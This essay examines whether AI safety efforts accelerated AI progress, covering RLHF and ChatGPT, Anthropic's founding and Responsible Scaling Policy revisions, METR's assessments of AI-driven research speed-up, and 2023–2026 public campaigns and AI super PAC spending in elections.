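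*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers to train InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The smaller model didn't know more than GPT-3, and the training slightly worsened results on some standard tests. RLHF mostly made the model's existing abilities easier to use.

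Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment was now a more cost-effective way to serve OpenAI's customers than training larger models. They also had a safety reason to want the method to be cheap and popular, since companies might not adopt one that made their models worse. RLHF's low cost therefore made it both promising for safety and good for business.

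The safety gains were real but limited. InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text. But it generally did what users asked even when that was harmful, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) used the same methods and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. John Schulman, who led the work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that contractors found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully, but had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. The resulting model was more consistent. When asked about Christopher Columbus's supposed arrival in the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly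 users two months after its launch.

### Did it speed up AI much?

In January 2023 Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF had not mattered much commercially, that others would have developed it anyway, and that safety research needed it. His "wild" guess was that everything he did on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

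Oliver Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano objected at first, then found that Habryka was counting total investment of $200–500 billion a year, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so by his numbers RLHF brought AGI forward by 4 to 16 weeks. Both men were guessing before most of the investment that followed ChatGPT had been made, so even the higher figure may be too low.

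Much depends on whether imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, as Christiano claims. Imitation alone did clearly worse in the InstructGPT experiments, where contractors preferred the full method about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) gives a likely reason, which it takes from Llama 2's developers at Meta. Ranking answers is easier than writing them, and people can recognise a better answer than they could write.

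But there was a stronger alternative. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022), OpenAI had trained an earlier model, text-davinci-002, to imitate both human answers and its own models' highest-scoring ones. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF, and Christiano thought the improvement was modest. Text-davinci-003 came out the same week as ChatGPT but caused far less excitement, which suggests that ChatGPT's free and simple chat window mattered a lot. Schulman told Patel that someone could have come fairly close to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning by repeatedly correcting the model's answers and training it on the corrections.

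Christiano therefore seems right that reinforcement learning itself wasn't essential. But both these alternatives still train a model on people's judgements of its own answers, which is the more important half of RLHF. Models without that half did not do well as products. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* contrasts ChatGPT with Galactica, a model Meta had withdrawn two weeks earlier because it made up nonsense. The two used the same basic technology, but Meta had not refined Galactica with human feedback. This is only one example, and Galactica's focus on science probably made its errors more embarrassing.

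### Would others have developed it?

The basic idea was already public. Christiano and colleagues wrote that they followed the approach Riad Akrour's group had published in 2012, and that their main contribution was making it work with modern neural networks. By 2019 other researchers had used human feedback to train systems for translation and dialogue.

Even so, OpenAI's main rivals were slow to use RLHF in products. Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, which Schulman remembers as more for fun than for practical help. Google's researchers had also trained models to follow instructions using existing public datasets. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on that data, their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model 78% of the time. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, but one of the senior researchers behind it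 was Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier led language model work on OpenAI's safety team. Anthropic used RLHF too, and many of its staff had also come from OpenAI. Meta used it for *Llama 2* (2023), after OpenAI had published the method and ChatGPT had shown how valuable it was.

Schulman was Christiano's best candidate for someone who would have done it anyway. He was an expert in reinforcement learning who turned to language models after GPT-3. In an interview with Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, Schulman said that the safety team's work came first and that he then decided to "jump on the bandwagon". The safety team did influence him, but someone with his skills who was trying to make GPT-3 useful would probably have tried something similar before long. Without the safety researchers, the method might have arrived a year or two later. Usable chatbots would have been delayed less than that, because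 companies could have improved their models in cruder ways in the meantime.

One commenter told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work had achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to the harm. If the method arrived a year early, its overall effect depends on whether the extra year of use by safety researchers outweighed the harm from companies selling it a year sooner.

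### Did safety research need it?

Christiano argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until someone has tried the basic solution. Several proposals build on RLHF to supervise AI systems that are smarter than people. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. If nobody has built RLHF, it is also hard to convince engineers that it will eventually fail in some subtle way.

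Christiano admitted that timing is the weak point. He had expected these more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small versions of GPT-3, and later thought he had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3 either. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

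Faster progress also hurts safety research itself. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of models before the next replaces it.

Christiano also defended RLHF by arguing that holding it back would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up in a sudden, more dangerous rush. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies directly to him that removing an overhang just means discovering capabilities sooner. It also argues that small early advances compound into large ones, so people should need overwhelming evidence before advancing capabilities for the sake of safety.

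A researcher on DeepMind's alignment team replied that compounding doesn't have this effect under ordinary exponential growth. Suppose capabilities double every year and a discovery raises them by 1%. Every later milestone then arrives about five days sooner (log₂(1.01) years), however early the discovery was made. The reply is correct if the discovery doesn't change the growth rate. But a discovery that attracts new investors and competitors can raise it, and the gap then keeps widening. ChatGPT plausibly had that effect, so the critics' conclusion may be right even though their model doesn't support it.

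### Where the method stands in 2026

RLHF is still widely used. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls it the dominant technique for shaping a language model's behaviour after its initial training. Altman's essay for OpenAI's tenth anniversary lists the 2017 experiments among the lab's foundational results.

RLHF has also changed. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how AI systems now provide some of the feedback that people used to give, and how models for mathematics and coding learn from rewards that a program can verify. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises engineers to use such rewards wherever they can, because they are cheap and harder to exploit, and to keep learned reward models for open-ended tasks such as being helpful. A program can check whether code passes its tests without human judgment. If much of the recent progress comes from rewards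 of this kind, RLHF affected the race mainly by making the first wave of products arrive sooner.

### Interpretability and capability evaluations

Some people now have the same worry about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers who understand a model well enough to find a dangerous goal might also see how to make it more capable. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* is an essay that opposes this kind of caution. It quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who supports interpretability research but wants to keep private any findings that could significantly advance capabilities, and two Convergence Analysis researchers, whose advice includes switching to safer topics.

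The essay argues that such caution does more harm than good, because alignment researchers learn less from one another and the people building AI never see their work. It cites an admission from inside MIRI that the institute had been more secretive than its evidence justified. One commenter proposes that if others will inevitably discover an idea on the way to AGI, a safety researcher can keep it private until they do, and then work on it openly. That compromise would have suited RLHF fairly well, since Christiano thought others were bound to develop it and the follow-up research had to wait anyway.

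Capability evaluations, which test what AI systems can do, raise a similar problem. Governments need to know when a model becomes dangerous, but a good test also gives developers a target and shows investors how fast AI is improving. In *Expert Survey* (2025), one respondent worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities might help advance those capabilities enough to cancel out its safety benefits. Some critics think that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, contributes more to acceleration than its staff believe. It is hard to name a result from either field that has helped a product as much as InstructGPT did, so these worries have so far rested more on analogy than on evidence.

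A different concern is misuse. *Position* (2026) warns that censors can also use methods for controlling what a model says, but it opposes stopping alignment research, because badly aligned models have already harmed people.

### Why the sign is hard to judge in advance

To foresee the commercial effect of RLHF in 2017, someone would have had to predict from results on backflips and Atari games that language models would become very capable but frustrating to use, and that human feedback would make them easier to use. Even Christiano's first attempt with a language model that year didn't look promising enough to scale up. They would also have had to judge how soon others would develop the method and whether an overhang was worse than a faster start.

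Some papers propose screening research beforehand. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that alignment papers include a short assessment of how their techniques could be misused. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) suggests a safety fund that would support only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capabilities. The fund would probably have approved RLHF in 2017, when AI systems had few general capabilities for its results to correlate with. It might well have rejected RLHF by 2022, but by then companies had reason to pay for the work themselves.

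Good evidence of RLHF's commercial value appeared before ChatGPT. Habryka says he spent about two years before the launch arguing that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. As he remembers it, Christiano thought this unlikely because, if it were true, more people who wanted to advance capabilities would already have been working on RLHF. In early 2022, OpenAI's own researchers measured how much more people liked the outputs of models trained with it. A few weeks of strategic research at that point could have produced a decent forecast, while OpenAI still had to decide how much to publish and what to release. But OpenAI was selling access to its models, so a forecast that customers would love the new ones would have been a reason to go ahead.

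## Anthropic: a third lab founded on safety grounds

In 2021 Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and a group of colleagues left OpenAI after a dispute with its leaders and founded Anthropic. They had seen the troubles of a safety-minded lab firsthand. By then DeepMind had belonged to Google for seven years and OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, so people who worried about AI had a chance to learn from both labs.

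Members of the group had also helped to speed AI up. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy, says that several of them worked out the scaling laws in 2019 and led the effort to train GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Dario Amodei wanted OpenAI to build the largest model it could, as fast as it could, and then hold it back for a while. But this plan depended on decisions that weren't his to make, and in June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3.

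Hao describes the split as both a disagreement about safety and a struggle for power. One person who left told her that frontier models would keep getting more expensive to train, so anyone who wanted to start a new lab was "on a clock".

### Why they wanted a frontier lab

Anthropic's main argument is that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models. Some dangers may not appear until AI is close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate between AI systems, work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. Paul Christiano's experience at OpenAI supports this, since most of the research that followed up on human feedback didn't work well on a model as small as GPT-3.

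The founders also hoped that a careful company near the front of the field would set standards for others to copy. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and told *Time* that he wanted an industry "where everyone can be the good guy".

The first argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, not that they need to own a company that builds them. But probably no lab would have given outsiders enough access in 2021, and even now outsiders get it on the labs' terms.

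In an essay, Anthropic admitted that its approach involved a "difficult trade-off", because safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. The researcher Matuschak objects in *Anthropic*, a note on the essay, that it never discusses incentives. Founders, funders and employees would all have strong reasons to accelerate, and Anthropic didn't explain why they would resist. It also didn't discuss how its actions would affect other labs. In his 2015 emails, Altman likewise never asked whether a new lab would make Google more dangerous.

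People who feared AI funded Anthropic's first years. Jaan Tallinn led the first round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz joined it on Holden Karnofsky's advice. About a year later Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made by far the largest early investment, $500 million for non-voting shares. Amazon later invested $8 billion. The early money probably mattered most to how quickly Anthropic could start. The founders had just built GPT-3, so ordinary investors would presumably have backed them eventually, though perhaps with more demands.

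### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. For about half a year, it passed up the chance to be first to launch the kind of product that later made OpenAI famous. A company that cared only about winning would probably have released it.

The restraint may still have contributed to the race. Mallaby reports that OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT that November because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release its own chatbot.

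A cautious lab can have this effect merely by existing. As an invented example, suppose three more months of testing are worth $10 million to a company, and it expects to lose $50 million if a competitor launches first. It should wait only if the chance of a competitor launching in those months is below 10/50, or 20%. If each competitor has a 10% chance of launching, then with two competitors the chance that at least one launches is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and the company keeps testing. With three, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, and the company launches now.

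The third competitor may have no plans to launch, but the others can't see its plans and have to act on what they believe about it. If Anthropic had announced that it had a good chatbot and would keep it private for a year, rivals might not have believed the promise, and they would have learned that such a chatbot was possible.

The rumour probably brought ChatGPT forward by months at most, because OpenAI already had the method and a suitable model. Anthropic's decision to wait may have delayed the boom by about as much. So the episode is weak evidence about whether Anthropic had sped AI up by the end of 2022. It is better evidence that one lab can't hold an industry back by waiting, and may lose its lead by trying.

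### Assurances about the frontier

In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It said it would also be "thoughtful" about demonstrating new capabilities, and that it had begun to release Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller.

Remmelt Ellen, the AI Safety Camp organiser who opposes safety work inside the labs, took this to mean that Anthropic wouldn't release anything much more capable than ChatGPT. A month later TechCrunch obtained an investor presentation in which Anthropic proposed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the day. Ellen and others felt misled, especially since they learned about the plan from a journalist.

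Anthropic later released features that ChatGPT lacked. In July 2023 Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 Anthropic released the first AI agent that could operate a web browser by itself, though it worked poorly.

Whether this broke a promise depends on what one thinks Anthropic promised. The published essay covers publication and demonstrations, and it plainly says that the company would work with frontier models. Even Ellen accepts that none of these releases was a major advance and that someone could argue Anthropic had kept its word. But supporters gave money and career advice partly because they had the impression that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier. Anthropic benefited from that impression while it lasted, though donors who wanted such a commitment should have asked for it in writing.

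### The scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

The policy was never quite as firm as it sounded, because it had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the policy's first version, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if another company was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

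Anthropic made other changes as the thresholds came closer. In March 2025, it dropped its promise to define each level of safeguards before it reached the one below. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards to a model, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, some of them good. It argued, for example, that an insider who steals a model adds little to the risk of biological weapons, because that risk comes mainly from large numbers of users. Still, commitments bind a company only weakly if it can rewrite them shortly before they become burdensome.

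Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, led the largest revision, which came on 24 February 2026. The table compares the earlier policy with the version in force since July 2026.

| | 2023–2025 | Since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, with an exception that depends on rivals | No general duty to pause |
| Current protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
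| Protection of models against theft by states | Required at a future level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Safeguards for more advanced AI | Planned two levels ahead, though never fully defined | Specified only for the next level |
| Overall assessment of risk | Not required | A public report every three to six months |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet. Shane Legg made much the same point to Yudkowsky in 2008, and it may well be correct. But the argument also gives any leading lab a permanent reason not to stop. Carl Shulman replied to Legg that people apply the argument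 in a biased way, and that concern is just as relevant now.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came round to it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise nobody will keep. The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason to deny that it had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could badly hurt the company. Williams and Freund still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if Anthropic really thinks only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

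Anthropic is still committed to delaying in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic would delay until its own were as good. Neither applies in an ordinary close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

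### Late 2026

Anthropic no longer trails anyone by much. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its index of benchmarks, and that Claude did better on tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. Anthropic also uses its models to build their successors, so how fast they are improving matters a great deal.

METR, the independent evaluator, has checked Anthropic's answers to this question three times. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and vague questions.

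In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the factor might plausibly be above two. The difference matters because doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

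The third and largest study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models, so a doubling is likely but far from certain.

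Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra is at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. AI capabilities depend on better algorithms and on more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are equally important:

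rate of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Labour must then rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelve. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because METR has found that people are bad at answering such questions.

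Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research. The redactions also protect the company's commercial lead and leave the public to trust METR's judgement. However, without Anthropic's cooperation, nobody outside the company would have known that the August report was too reassuring.

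Anthropic defines doubling as a year in which AI advances as much as it previously would have in two. If a typical year once made training 9 times more effective, a doubled year would make it 81 times more effective. The company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such progress, AI is plausibly the cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. It revised the definition in April and again in July. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra argued that it already had. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on progress it had observed from current ones.

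Under the current policy, this doesn't require Anthropic to stop. It has to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all its critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and get outside review of its risk reports. These measures could catch a dangerous model, but they would do little to slow the race.

### Who controls the company

The founders seem to have learned most from OpenAI about control. OpenAI's safety researchers built GPT-3 in 2020 but could not decide what happened to it. When the board fired the chief executive in 2023, it could not keep him out. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public leaves ordinary shareholders with almost no power. According to Fortune (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. On almost everything else, a single share held by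 the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote.

This should make it easier for Anthropic to turn down profitable but dangerous work. It doesn't protect anyone from the founders' own mistakes, though, and Ellen doubts that the trust will. Ellen notes that the trust's recent choices for the board, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, were known for making companies grow, and that the director with the most background in AI safety had left. The trust has gained some power since then. In April 2026 it won the right to demand outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But employees could still leave, which is the problem that defeated OpenAI's board. And the founders would still have an incentive to keep up with OpenAI even if no shareholder could vote against them.

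### Ellen's charge and the defence

Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists". They scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3, published the recipe, and then started a company that competed on capabilities. Ellen thinks each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing else the founders did could make up for it. Ellen also accuses Anthropic of lobbying for weak rules and building ties with the military. Ellen acknowledges that this case is one-sided and that Anthropic has released its models less recklessly than OpenAI.

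The strongest evidence for the charge predates Anthropic. Hao reports that many OpenAI researchers doubted Amodei's plan for GPT-3 and that some wanted to scale up more gradually. But this is a reason to regret what the group did at OpenAI, and Ellen's argument about that work doesn't carry over to the founding of Anthropic. If the group had stayed, they would presumably have kept building larger models, with Altman deciding when to release them. Their departure also took much of the GPT-3 team from OpenAI, which may have slowed it for a while. The harm from founding Anthropic is the extra investment and competition it brought, minus whatever its rivals lost. On balance, it probably still sped up AI development, and by 2026 the effect may be large.

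Anthropic's defenders can point to its influence on other companies. Williams and Freund count 11 that adopted similar safety policies, and say these policies helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is the best support for the founders' hope that rivals would copy a careful leader. But rivals can copy a weakened policy as easily as a strong one, and a company can adopt a safety policy without changing any decisions because of it.

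The company's safety research is harder to weigh. Anthropic regularly publishes work on looking inside models and testing their behaviour, and anyone can use it. Ellen thinks the work on looking inside models has made little progress on the hard problems and makes rapid scaling look safer than it is. Some of the researchers would have done similar work elsewhere, though perhaps on weaker models.

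Anthropic also has political influence, because a leading AI company that warns about AI is harder to dismiss than a charity. Brinsa reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. But in 2024 Anthropic used its influence to oppose parts of a California safety bill that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, and it gave the bill lukewarm support only after amendments.

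Founding Anthropic very likely sped up AI. The odds that it also raised the risk are close to even, because its effect on other companies' safety could outweigh the lost time or be negligible. Internal records from OpenAI and Google would help settle the question, much as the emails from Musk's lawsuit did for OpenAI's founding. Ellen is probably right if executives at those companies repeatedly cut testing short because of something Anthropic had released or might release, but the defence is much stronger if they delayed models to satisfy policies they had copied from Anthropic.

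Anthropic's conduct will also be evidence. It has declared its threshold met, so its commitment to delay when it is clearly ahead could now apply. To honor that commitment, Anthropic would have to judge that no competitor was close, which is difficult when competitors keep their best models private, and then give up revenue while they caught up. It would be hard to keep calling its founders accelerationists if it did that, but Ellen's description would fit much better if Anthropic had a clear lead and found a reason not to delay.

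## Public campaigns since 2023: the pause letter, regulation and the industry's response

Before 2023, people who worried about AI risk mostly tried to influence a few founders, donors and researchers. After ChatGPT, more of them turned to the public and lawmakers. A campaign doesn't train models or publish techniques, so it can't speed up AI the way a new lab can. But critics expected campaigns to backfire in other ways.

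One worry was that warnings about AI's power might create hype and attract investors and governments. Another was that the cause might become polarised, with one political party opposing it because the other supported it. Companies might also organise against regulation and win weaker rules than they would otherwise have faced. And if advocates demanded emergency measures and no disaster followed, people might stop listening to them.

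### The pause letter

The best-known campaign began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories wanted all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm caused by AI.

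More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it a week later. The total is now 31,810.

No leading lab paused, and the signatories had no way to make them all stop together. Some of their smaller requests had more success. In November 2023, for example, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up a government institute to test advanced models. The letter may have helped, but ChatGPT had already given governments plenty of reason to pay attention.

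### Musk and xAI

xAI was not an effect of the letter, although Musk launched the company after signing. eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company* cites a Nevada business filing that dates the company to 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter.

Isaacson describes several motives, all of which predate the letter. Musk resented having founded and funded OpenAI only to be left out of its success. He also worried that chatbots from Microsoft and Google would be politically biased, and that AI might turn against humanity. So fear of AI probably helped lead to the founding of another lab, as it had with OpenAI, but Musk had been publicly warning about AI since at least 2014.

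The dates do raise a different suspicion, that Musk wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so a newcomer could have kept working until it reached that level. Dawn's *Elon Musk forms artificial intelligence company* (2023) reports that by mid-April he had bought thousands of expensive processors.

There is also evidence that Musk meant what he signed. When xAI launched publicly in July, its adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon’*). A year later, Musk supported a California safety bill that would have covered his own company. He could easily have both feared AI and wanted to win. Whatever his motives, his signature gave critics an easy reason to call the letter self-serving.

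### A premature obituary

By the spring of 2024 the campaign looked like a failure. A Bloomberg column, republished in The Irish Times as *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more*, declared that the AI safety movement had died that May. The columnist had some good evidence, since the pause petition had got nowhere and the leading companies had all just released better products. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had also issued guidance with colleagues that stressed research funding and America's lead over China. The columnist added that when states rush to regulate something, the federal government usually steps in with rules that aren't too burdensome.

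The column was right that the companies would keep speeding up, but its political forecast was poor. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a far more radical statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the pause letter. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026 even the leaders of some frontier labs were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Congress had still not overridden the states' AI laws by then.

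Signing a letter takes little effort, and much of this change probably came from progress in AI. But anyone who judged the pause letter after 14 months would have been far too confident that the cause was finished. Judgements about the 2026 elections, made after one month, deserve at least as much caution.

### California's two bills

The columnist complained that a California bill would require advance approval for advanced AI systems. This was presumably SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced that February. That bill would have let companies assess their own models. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued such a developer if its violations led to serious harm.

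OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and Wiener drew on their report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. They don't have to hire auditors or show that they can shut a model down.

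California passed a weaker law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, which makes the bill harder to call a backfire. A modest bill might have passed in 2024, in which case advocates lost a year by asking for too much. But SB 1047 may also have made companies more willing to accept the later law.

Of the efforts described here, the experts' report comes closest to strategic research, and it improved the next attempt. But Newsom commissioned it only because a bill had reached his desk. Without that failed attempt, there would have been much less demand for the report.

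### The campaign groups

The fight over SB 1047 also gave AI investors a reason to worry about state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate removed a provision from a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules. A month later, some of the investors who wanted such a provision helped launch Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wanted a single national framework to replace state laws, because the industry says state laws would slow development and help China (The Next Web, 2026). SB 53 wasn't yet law, so its passage can't have prompted the launch, though the threat of bills like it may have.

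Leading the Future copied a method from the cryptocurrency industry. A group using this method raises so much money that politicians are afraid to cross it, and it improves its win record by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. One of Leading the Future's leaders, Josh Vlasto, had advised Fairshake, a crypto super PAC that spent heavily in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In 2026, Fairshake reported that it had backed the winner in about 92% of its races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

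People who wanted stricter rules responded with Public First, a rival network. Brad Carson, one of its leaders, told NOTUS that the goal was to show candidates they needn't fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep". Other groups joined in to attack the AI industry's allies. The table draws on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to these groups.

| Group | Main sources of money | Aim | Results in the general election |
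|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light regulation, set nationally | Lost three competitive races, but won safe seats and a House seat in Florida |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive and researchers, with company money for an allied nonprofit | Binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won, and most of its Republicans lost |
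| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money politically toxic | Every candidate they opposed lost |

According to Gage, Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million on candidates and the other side spent $44.4 million, for a total of about $72 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by White that puts the total at $79 million.

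Neither figure covers everything, so it would be rash to conclude that the safety side had more money. Leading the Future said by April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), yet it ended the campaign with just over $20 million. Some of the difference may be pledges that donors hadn't yet paid. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

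### The New York primary

The biggest fight was in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores later said that the industry's spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had a reason to find something good in his defeat, but the industry's later behaviour supports his claim. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

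### The November results

On 3 November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum in a competitive race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Republicans whom the network backed in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Wiener's election to Congress, two years after the veto of his first AI bill, was good news for Public First.

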